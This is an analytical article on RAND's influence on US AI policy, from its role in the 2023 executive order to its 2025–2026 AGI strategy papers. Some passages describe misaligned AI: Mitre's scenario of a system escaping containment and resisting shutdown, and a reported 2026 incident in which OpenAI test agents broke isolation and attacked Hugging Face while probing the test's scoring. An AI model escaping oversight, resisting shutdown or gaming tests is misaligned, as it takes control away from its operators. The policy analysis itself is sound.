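The closest match between Alstott's testimony and the order is the figure of 10²⁶. It is good evidence that he and the drafters were thinking along the same lines, but weaker evidence that he gave them the number. He described 10²⁶ as several times more than anyone had used to train a model, so anyone who wanted a limit just above existing models and rounded to a power of ten would have chosen the same figure. Alstott was also reportedly helping to write the order, so he may have known what was in the draft when he testified. His testimony could then have followed the draft instead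 of shaping it.

Alstott told the senators that existing AI models could already help terrorists carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. No experiment at RAND had established this, and four months later the study he had supervised reported that chatbots had given its teams no measurable help in planning such attacks. Mitt Romney, a Republican on the panel, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Alstott noted, as RAND witnesses do, that the opinions were his own, but Romney presumably heard a RAND expert stating a fact.

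### The worry inside RAND

Bordelon's recording also contained complaints from RAND employees about its AI work. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), a Politico newsletter featuring an interview with Bordelon, reported that some feared RAND had become a way to put the ideas of effective altruism into policy since taking Open Philanthropy's money. This is a serious charge because RAND's federal research centres must by rule be objective and independent, and its health and education researchers could lose clients if officials came to see RAND as one donor's tool.

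Bordelon said in the interview that he was less concerned about former officials advising the White House than about their links to a movement close to the leading AI companies. He had heard that Open Philanthropy rarely asked grantees to do more than focus on a particular area. But he said the grants were so large and so welcome that researchers in Washington who doubted the danger of an AI catastrophe were reluctant to say so publicly. He described an echo chamber in which think tanks that shared a donor all came to call catastrophe the main problem with AI. He also acknowledged that even critics thought most of these people sincerely believed in the danger.

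This kind of influence is hard to prove because it consists of things people don't say. RAND offers some evidence against it. Employees complained at a meeting, and the month after Bordelon's article, RAND published its reassuring result on chatbots and biological weapons. But a researcher at a small think tank that depends on one donor is in a weaker position than someone at RAND, which still gets most of its money from government.

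Nevo defended RAND by saying that it has advised policymakers for decades. "It is literally what we do", he told VentureBeat, and he complained that the Politico article had a conspiratorial tone. His defence is a good answer to anyone who thinks a think tank shouldn't help with an executive order, because governments pay RAND for advice and the officials who take it remain responsible for the result. But it doesn't answer the employees, who were asking why RAND gave advice on this subject and whose concerns the advice reflected.

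Nevo's explanation of the personal ties was more convincing. He said effective altruists (EAs) were until recently one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field was likely to have met them. That explains why people in the field knew effective altruists, but some of the ties were closer. VentureBeat found an online profile in which Nevo said he was excited about "almost anything EA-related", and Politico called both Matheny and Alstott well-known effective altruists. The profile is stronger evidence of Nevo's outlook than his own account of his motives, which people with many different beliefs could have given.

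VentureBeat's reporter argued that readers should know about such beliefs even if the research is sound. This seems right, and disclosing them would take RAND little effort. RAND already discloses who pays for its reports, which lets readers allow for a funder's views, and readers need to be told about a shared outlook to allow for that too.

### Horizon's fellows

Cruz's letter also brought up the Horizon Institute for Public Service and its technology fellows. Citing Horizon's website, he wrote that Matheny sat on its board. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows in 2022.

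By October 2023 Horizon was paying more than a dozen fellows, according to Politico. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate's work on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who proposed licensing AI companies, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments.

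Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, thought fellows in Congress should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the programme has no policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and doesn't send fellows to particular offices in Congress. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 partly supports each man, as it said the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued "ideological diversity".

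The fellowships show that the donor could place people it found suitable close to lawmakers. They are weak evidence about the executive order, which the White House wrote. Neither Politico's October article nor Cruz's letter claims that a Horizon fellow worked on the order. One fellow had worked for Cruz's own committee, largely on a law about semiconductors, and later joined its staff. The Democrats had the majority, so Cruz may not have chosen the fellow.

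The order is some evidence against a closed network. Most of it deals with problems critics accused the network of neglecting, including discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs. Biden promised to build on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the sharpest of these critics, had helped write. People worried about catastrophe may have dominated the drafting of section 4, but others clearly had a say in the rest.

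### Matheny's months as an Anthropic trustee

Matheny was also connected to Anthropic, a company that the order would affect. Anthropic had created a trust to give people with no financial interest in the company some power over its board, and its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* names him among the five initial trustees. The board had picked them after a year of searching and interviewing, so he had probably been in contact with the company for some time. The trustees would appoint a growing number of directors, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic hoped they would ensure, for instance, that its leaders checked future models for catastrophic risks and protected them from attacks by states, both of which RAND also studied.

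Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust on September 19, 2023, the same day that Alstott testified. Matheny left the trust in December 2023. A comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes Anthropic's explanation that he stepped down to prevent possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. VentureBeat had reported that his term was due to end on December 31 anyway. He left in the same month as the Politico article, but the dates don't show whether the article prompted him to leave.

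Cruz was therefore wrong when he told Matheny in September 2024 that "you are one of five members". His letter cites Anthropic's original announcement, but Matheny had stopped being a trustee about nine months earlier. Cruz's complaint doesn't depend on this error, because Matheny was a trustee when he told his staff about RAND's help with the order and when Biden signed it.

How serious the conflict was depends on what Matheny stood to gain. He had no financial stake, and Jeffrey Hiday, the RAND spokesman, said RAND had reviewed the seat for conflicts of interest. The trust's power over Anthropic was also uncertain. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could apparently change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent.

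There is also evidence that Matheny, an Anthropic trustee, wasn't following the company's wishes. He recommended licensing for advanced AI to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*, although Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

Still, someone who helps oversee an AI company and believes in its mission may find it hard to judge rules for that company as an outsider would, even without owning shares in it. When Anthropic said that Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, it accepted that such conflicts could arise. RAND could have foreseen them in September, when it was already advising on the policies that would govern companies like Anthropic. This is the strongest point for Matheny's critics, though nothing shows that his seat changed the order's text.

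### The Senate letter

Cruz wrote his letter less than two months before the 2024 presidential election, and much of it is about Kamala Harris, the vice president and Democratic candidate. He argued that the Biden administration had suppressed Americans' speech on social media under the pretext of fighting disinformation, and now wanted to do the same with AI. He thought RAND had helped with both.

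The two disinformation contracts Cruz cited reveal little about Matheny, because the Department of Homeland Security gave them to RAND in September 2021 and June 2022, before he became its president. Cruz also cited an April 2024 RAND paper that suggested content moderation requirements for AI platforms, and he had a fair point that such requirements could affect speech.

Cruz wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy has given OpenAI a grant, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, has invested in Anthropic, but neither company controls it. Cruz also noted that Tasha McCauley, a part-time researcher at RAND, had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023. This did connect RAND to OpenAI, but the letter doesn't link her to the order.

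Cruz called the order a plan for the government "to control AI development". The reporting rule didn't give the government that kind of control, since companies could ignore any concerns about their reports. A stronger argument is that reporting is a first step towards control. Once officials have a list of powerful models and their test results, they can more easily justify requiring a licence, and small developers may avoid work that would put them on the list. Matheny and Alstott did want licensing, so Cruz had reason to suspect that RAND hoped the rule would lead to it. Matheny had argued for licensing before Congress. When Alstott emailed his own licensing proposal that April, he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet because, according to RAND, it was not yet final.

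He gave RAND until September 27 to answer five requests. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* summarises them:

1. Explain RAND's role in drafting the order.
2. Identify RAND staff who had worked with or for the federal government.
3. Identify every federal grant or contract since January 20, 2021 that concerned disinformation or AI.
4. List all meetings with federal employees between June 1 and November 1, 2023.
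5. Provide all documents and research RAND had given the government since January 20, 2021.

The lists of meetings and documents would do much to settle the argument about the drafts, because they would show who met whom before Biden signed and what wording RAND had offered. The rest of the request is unusually broad for an institution that works mainly for the government.

### After the repeal

The RAND paper that Cruz quoted in his letter had warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and advised Congress to consider more permanent laws. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The reporting rule ended with the order because it had never become law.

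The repeal shows how fragile this kind of influence is. Matheny and Alstott could help shape the order partly because they had worked with the people in charge, who left office with Biden. An order is quicker to obtain than a law, which is presumably why people who expected dangerous AI within a few years thought it worth the effort. But a later president can revoke an order without Congress.

Trump's technology advisers also attacked what they saw as burdensome safety efforts and licensing regimes, and Trump presented his policy as the opposite of Biden's, according to Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026). This side had wealthy supporters too. Bordelon had noted in 2023 that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and other venture capitalists were increasingly worried that effective altruists were slowing AI down.

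Criticism of Matheny's network continued after the order was revoked. On April 17, 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, while working at the White House in 2021 and 2022, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET, his former think tank at Georgetown, to help write AI policy. Buchanan was later a main designer of Biden's limits on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged Trump to keep the limits, but his administration rescinded the rule.

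Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Some critics see a conflict of interest, because CSET got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz was an investor in Anthropic. The reimbursements weaken the charge, since taxpayers, not the donor, paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

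The newspaper asked RAND for a comment from Matheny and published none. RAND had little to answer, because the documents are about the White House before Matheny came to RAND and don't concern Executive Order 14110. They are more useful as evidence of how he works. He brought a colleague from CSET into the White House, and Alstott, who had worked with him there, then ran one of his first new centres at RAND. Matheny seems to have acted on his belief that "personnel is policy" at both places. He recruits people he already knows and trusts, which lets him move fast but also leads his critics to see a closed circle.

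In May 2026 Fortune reported that Trump's team was close to adopting many of Biden's AI policies. Trump was reportedly considering an executive order to set up a joint body of government and industry. His advisers had denounced Biden's approach for more than a year and had no sympathy for Matheny's circle. That they were now returning to parts of Biden's approach suggests that events would have pushed Washington towards some oversight of advanced AI even if RAND had not been involved in 2023.

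## Artificial general intelligence and loss of control

Matheny and Alstott put biological attacks near the top of the dangers AI might bring, but some of their colleagues did not. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a newsletter that appeared less than five months after Biden signed his order, five RAND researchers each named the risk that worried them most:

- Jeff Alstott, the head of TASP, feared the return of smallpox. He said that lack of knowledge had historically held attackers back, and that AI could supply it now that they need little special equipment.
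- Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the ethics of new technology, thought AI might be a "slow-moving catastrophe" like climate change. It would gradually weaken the institutions and the freedom to act that people need for a meaningful life.
- Jonathan Welburn worried about inequality. In his worst case the owners of capital end up with all the new technology, the wealth and the decisions, though he expected humanity to get through the shock eventually.
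- Edward Geist called AI "an amplifier for human stupidity". Machines might do what people ask for instead of what they want, or make human mistakes faster and in larger numbers.
- Nidhi Kalra was less worried about AI than about climate change, nuclear war and income inequality. Her main concern about AI was that people would find it even harder to tell fact from fiction.

Only Alstott named a deliberate attack, and nobody named an AI system that escapes human control. Geist came closest by describing a machine that follows the words of a request but misses its purpose. Such a machine is misaligned, but he was describing blunders. Part of the disagreement comes from the question. Alstott chose an event that could kill a great many people, while Boudreaux and Welburn chose harms that build up over years, so all three could be right. Kalra disagreed more deeply, because she compared AI with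 other dangers and ranked it below them.

*Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, an article on the news site The Debrief, also noted the split. Five panellists are too few to show how common each opinion was among RAND's staff. But RAND itself published the disagreement, which leaders trying to enforce one view of AI would be unlikely to do.

### The five problems

Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon strategist, and Joel Predd launched a RAND initiative on AGI in December 2023. They write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that it brings together technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists and philosophers to ask how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. They don't claim to know whether or when that will happen, but they think a country that assumes it won't could be "intellectually bankrupt" if it does.

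In February 2025 they published a paper on what AGI would mean for national security, and in March Mitre presented its argument to a Senate subcommittee. In his testimony, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. He then set out the five problems:

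1. AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back in kind. Rivals would fear such a weapon and hurry to get their own.
2. AGI might cause "systemic shifts" in power. For example, it might make hidden forces easier to find, or favour large numbers of weapons over a few precise ones. Mitre thinks that adopting a new technology matters more than being the first to invent it.
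3. AGI might help nonexperts to make dangerous weapons, as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step. Mitre accepts that knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as building it, but he thinks AI agents may come to do some of the work.
4. AGI systems might become "artificial entities" that act independently in the world.
5. The race to AGI might cause instability, whoever wins it. Leaders act on what they think a rival is about to achieve, so a wrong guess could start an arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

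Loss of control is the extreme case of the fourth problem. In Mitre's account, an AI system that is very good at programming escapes the computers meant to contain it and starts to act across the internet. If it is misaligned, it may then resist its operators' attempts to turn it off, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. This doesn't require hostility towards people, since staying on is useful for almost any goal.

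The biological attacks that Alstott feared fall under the third problem, although Mitre's example of it was malicious software. The other three problems are about power and conflict between states. Mitre did not mention human extinction in his testimony.

### Why Mitre won't pick one

Mitre's main advice is not to "over-optimize" for any one of the five problems. He gave RAND two examples in 2025. A crash programme like the Manhattan Project would make sense for a country that only wanted to stay ahead, but it might push China to race and make the world less stable. A moratorium until people know how to control AGI would deal with the danger of rogue AI, but China or another country might use the pause to get ahead and make weapons.

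Someone who reasons as Matheny did in his 2007 paper could object that the problems don't deserve equal weight, because very few of them could kill everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moratorium lowers the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people from 2 percent to 1 percent, but raises the chance of a war that kills 100 million from 5 percent to 10 percent. On average the moratorium saves 80 million lives from AI and loses 5 million to war, so a planner should accept the greater risk of war.

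Mitre could reply that an American moratorium wouldn't stop China. If China kept building and the moratorium lowered the risk of extinction by only 0.05 percentage points, it would save 4 million lives on average but lose 5 million. Counting future generations would favour the moratorium again. The argument depends heavily on whether a pause would bind other countries, and Mitre's experience in defence planning probably made him doubt that it would.

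Mitre's own recommendations are milder than either proposal. In a video that RAND published with his testimony, he wanted officials to keep up with the technology, look for military uses, and plan for emergencies such as a loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead. Looking for military uses could aggravate the fifth problem. He suggested that the government explore "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and a rival who learned of that search might well assume the worst.

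None of these steps would slow AI down, whereas Alstott had asked the Senate in 2023 for reviews that could hold back unsafe models. But he also joined Mitre and Predd to present the five problems at a Harvard Law School (2025) event that May.

### Whether rivals could hold back

In August 2025, RAND sorted the five problems by whether they give the United States and China reasons for conflict, competition or cooperation. Wonder weapons give them reasons for all three. Shifts in power and instability give them reasons to compete and to cooperate. Dangerous nonexperts and artificial entities give them reasons only to cooperate, because neither government gains from a terrorist's virus or from a system that nobody controls. As a precedent for cooperation, the researchers cited a November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear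 weapons.

On this view, diplomacy has its best chance with the two dangers closest to Matheny's concerns. But each country may suspect the other of cheating even if both want restraint. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models this problem mathematically. Each country first decides how closely to oversee its AI companies. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to keep to the agreement, race openly or cheat in secret.

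A much simpler version with invented numbers shows one of the results. Suppose a country gains 30 points by cheating and has an even chance of being caught. If it is caught, its rival's punishment takes away 10 points a year until AGI arrives. The expected punishment is 5 points for each remaining year, so cheating pays once AGI is less than six years away. Now suppose the country also fears that its haste will cause a catastrophe, which lowers the value of cheating by 10 points. Cheating then pays only in the last four years. Fear of catastrophe makes restraint last longer, but the agreement still fails as AGI gets close unless the rivals can also punish cheating after it arrives. The researchers advise governments to develop such penalties early.

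They also recommend registers of computing power, licensing, audits of facilities and reports of incidents. These measures keep much of the 2023 programme, including the licensing that Matheny and Alstott had called for and Trump's advisers later attacked. In the RAND model, the reason for them is new. A country that can't see what its own AI companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is keeping a promise. The researchers describe domestic oversight as "security architecture, not just regulation".

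RAND's staff have returned to game theory, which RAND had used to think about nuclear weapons. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the race as a series of moves by the United States and China.

### Crisis games

Predd's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which grew out of the 2023 initiative, uses games to study loss of control. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as senior officials at a National Security Council meeting and recommend a response to a crisis. The scenarios RAND has written up include "Robot Insurgency".

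RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games that the centre ran between June 2025 and February 2026. The scenarios include a surprise in cyberspace, energy crises in Europe and on the Korean peninsula, and one called "Remote Control". Players proposed immediate and longer-term responses, and the researchers collected the abilities and plans that players thought a government would need if "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse".

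In another set of seven games, China used disinformation to exploit Americans' anger about AI's effects on jobs and safety, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, the players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to act. They also found that the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. RAND therefore recommended retraining for workers, credible safety promises from companies, and faster ways to identify an attacker.

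These games can show what officials would lack in a crisis, but they are not evidence that the crisis is likely, because the researchers wrote it into the scenario.

No government client asked for the loss-of-control project or the propaganda games. The centre began the loss-of-control project itself, with RAND's operating income and gifts from several of GER's regular donors. RAND also began the propaganda games itself and paid for them from its own resources.

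### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two researchers outside the original initiative, treat war as the main risk in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published in April 2026. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that neither side is tempted to attack. They advise against either racing towards AGI as fast as possible or slowing progress towards it.

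The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, leaders feared that a surprise attack could destroy their nuclear weapons, so in a crisis they would feel pressure to fire first. By the late 1960s both superpowers had weapons that would survive an attack, so they could wait. David Frelinger, who started at RAND as a nuclear analyst, told RAND (2026) that the system became more forgiving of errors and misunderstandings. He and Karl Mueller want leaders to have the same kind of time in the AI competition. They compare that competition to a boat race down unmapped rapids, where a crew has little control over the current and much of the task is to stay upright.

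The comparison works only if the first country to reach AGI doesn't gain a crushing and permanent lead. A surviving missile force could destroy the attacker's cities, but it is less clear what would deter a country with a decisive advantage in AI. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that such an advantage is inevitable. Frelinger expects AI to develop unevenly from one field to another, which would prolong the transition.

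Their strategy barely addresses loss of control. Mueller said their overriding aim was to avoid disasters, above all a ruinous war with China, and acknowledged that people have other concerns about AI. That aim might even conflict with preventing loss of control. Spare data centres and power supplies would protect American AI from sabotage but might also make a runaway system harder to shut down.

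RAND researchers have also criticised a more aggressive idea called MAIM, for mutual assured AI malfunction. Under MAIM, each country would threaten to sabotage or attack the other's AI projects if they came close to dominance. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* sets out several objections:

- Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of targets involved, so the threat isn't credible.
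- Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike.
- A country that reached superintelligence before the attack came could probably prevent it, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

### The superintelligence strategy of September 2026

Five months after the Rideout paper, RAND published *Artificial Superintelligence: U.S. Strategy for an Uncertain Future*. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. RAND says on the web page for its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) that a growing number of experts think superintelligence is possible.

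Jack Clark of Anthropic summarised the strategy in his newsletter. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND calls it "Freedom of Action". Since nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go, the United States should spend money now to keep its choices open. Its stated purpose is to secure American advantage and to "ensure humanity’s survival with agency". It has four parts:

- Build a society in which people and AI can live together, with investment in AI safety, tools that preserve human control over decisions, and help for people whose lives AI disrupts.
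- Build the means to see what the most advanced systems can do, at home and abroad, and to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement.
- Overhaul the national security agencies.
- Prepare citizens, firms and governments to respond, with better information and emergency plans.

Human survival and national advantage both come first here, and Clark doesn't say in his summary which should take priority if they conflict. The pairing is close to a more formal version of Alstott's motto for TASP, "beat China and don't die".

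The first two parts closely follow a RAND paper from that March, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. In it, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that for humanity to benefit from AI, people must keep meaningful agency as they live alongside it, and rival powers must keep the world stable enough to make this possible. Boudreaux and Geist, who had both been on the 2024 panel, helped write the paper. Boudreaux had said in 2024 that AI might gradually take away people's agency, and keeping that agency became one of the paper's two conditions.

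A government that keeps its options open until it is certain may lose some of them. Tools to check an arms agreement may take years to develop, and in RAND's own model an agreement gets harder to enforce as AGI approaches. Some preparations also undermine others, since a country that gets ready to race gives its rivals less reason to believe in its restraint. In RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) had already compared six model strategies and looked for steps that the government wouldn't regret under any of them.

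### Chorev and strategic surprise

Matan Chorev, the division's current head, is most concerned about unpreparedness. He told RAND that he is a strategic planner by training and that planners tend to expect bad news. He said that events had forced American leaders to rethink nearly every national security strategy since the Cold War, and that some of those events were foreseeable. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) had made a similar point the year before, citing the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which pulled a president away from his chosen policy.

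Chorev is wary of claims that AI will change everything overnight. He and his colleague Salman Ahmed concluded that AI would mostly make countries less able to act independently, contrary to what many people expect. The United States and China would still need other countries' resources and markets, so neither could easily turn a lead in AI into dominance. The gap between them and emerging powers would widen, because no emerging power has the chips, money, talent and energy to build the most advanced AI.

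His mandate covers more than rivalry. He said that a failure to prepare could be catastrophic "for humanity itself", as well as for US national security. He and Matheny worry about the same scale of harm, but his concern comes from asking what could surprise a government, while Matheny's began with a virus and a calculation about future lives.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2025 Mitre described an AI that could "break out of the box" as a possibility. A limited version of this happened in July 2026. METR, RAND's partner in the Canary project, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of hacking skills in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

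The agents acted against their operator's wishes, and OpenAI says it discovered only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that they were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. The incident makes Mitre's fourth problem harder to dismiss as speculation, though it fell short of a full loss of control.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) is the closest of RAND's strategy papers to a response. It makes resilience and risk management central to national competition in AI, but it came out in the month of the attack, so the attack probably didn't prompt it. The emergency plans in the September strategy would apply to such cases, although Clark's outline doesn't mention the break-ins. RAND may also have advised officials in private.

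### What moved the emphasis

The emphasis of RAND's work on AGI moved from engineered pandemics and extinction to war, rivalry and surprise. Alstott began with smallpox. Mitre listed weapons for nonexperts as one of five problems, and Frelinger and Mueller wrote mainly about China. Extinction reappeared in September 2026, when preventing it was one part of a two-part goal. The change was smaller outside the AGI work, since CAST continued its biological research. Even so, the top four items on CAST's web page in October 2026 were the superintelligence strategy, an interview on biosecurity, a wargame about a US–China conflict and a comparison of how well the two countries spread new technology.

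New AI abilities best explain why RAND took up AGI when it did. It launched its initiative a year after ChatGPT. In 2025 it still described AI with human-level intelligence as a "what-if", and 16 months later it had a strategy for superintelligence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) also published a report in August 2026 on how AGI might change the balance between Washington and Beijing. RAND would probably have studied AGI under most other leaders, although it needed flexible money to start without a client.

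RAND's work on artificial general intelligence puts war and rivalry first because the people doing it came from defence and diplomacy. They chose contributors with similar training for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which Mitre and Predd edited with others. Most of the contributors are scholars of international relations. But not everyone doing this work was new to RAND. Frelinger had begun his career there working on nuclear weapons, and the Rideout paper uses ideas that RAND had worked on for decades. The focus on war and rivalry didn't go against Matheny's wishes, since he had put China among his priorities in 2022.

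The change of administration is the weakest explanation, because Mitre and Predd began their work 13 months before Trump returned to office. RAND still recommends licensing, though his return may have affected how it presents its proposals, since a government that has denounced safety rules is more likely to listen to an argument about China.

Some RAND scientists remain unconvinced by the most extreme scenario, human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, one of them discussed RAND's 2025 study of extinction scenarios and argued that it would be hard for AI to wipe out humanity.

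### Jobs, false information and bias

Two of the worries from the 2024 panel have since entered the AGI work. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on games in which advanced AI causes deep economic disruption, which is close to what Welburn feared. Michael Mazarr told RAND (2026) that a country's success with AI will depend more on its society than on its technology. He said France's scientists were as inventive as Britain's during the Industrial Revolution, but Britain had more capital for investors and better networks of engineers, and later spent decades on reforms such as limits on child labour.

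The AGI centre studies these harms mainly for their effect on national strength. In the propaganda games, lost jobs matter because China can exploit them, and false information is a foreign weapon. Someone who loses a job to AI, or can't tell whether a video is real, has a problem even if no rival takes advantage of it. RAND's research on Truth Decay treats false information as a problem of American public life. RAND also says its experts study AI in almost every area of policy, including the economy, health and well-being.

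Bias is not one of the five problems, and none of the 2024 panellists put it first. It could hardly become one under Mitre's approach, because an unfair hiring program doesn't change the balance of power or threaten a state. RAND's other divisions therefore still do most of its research on bias.
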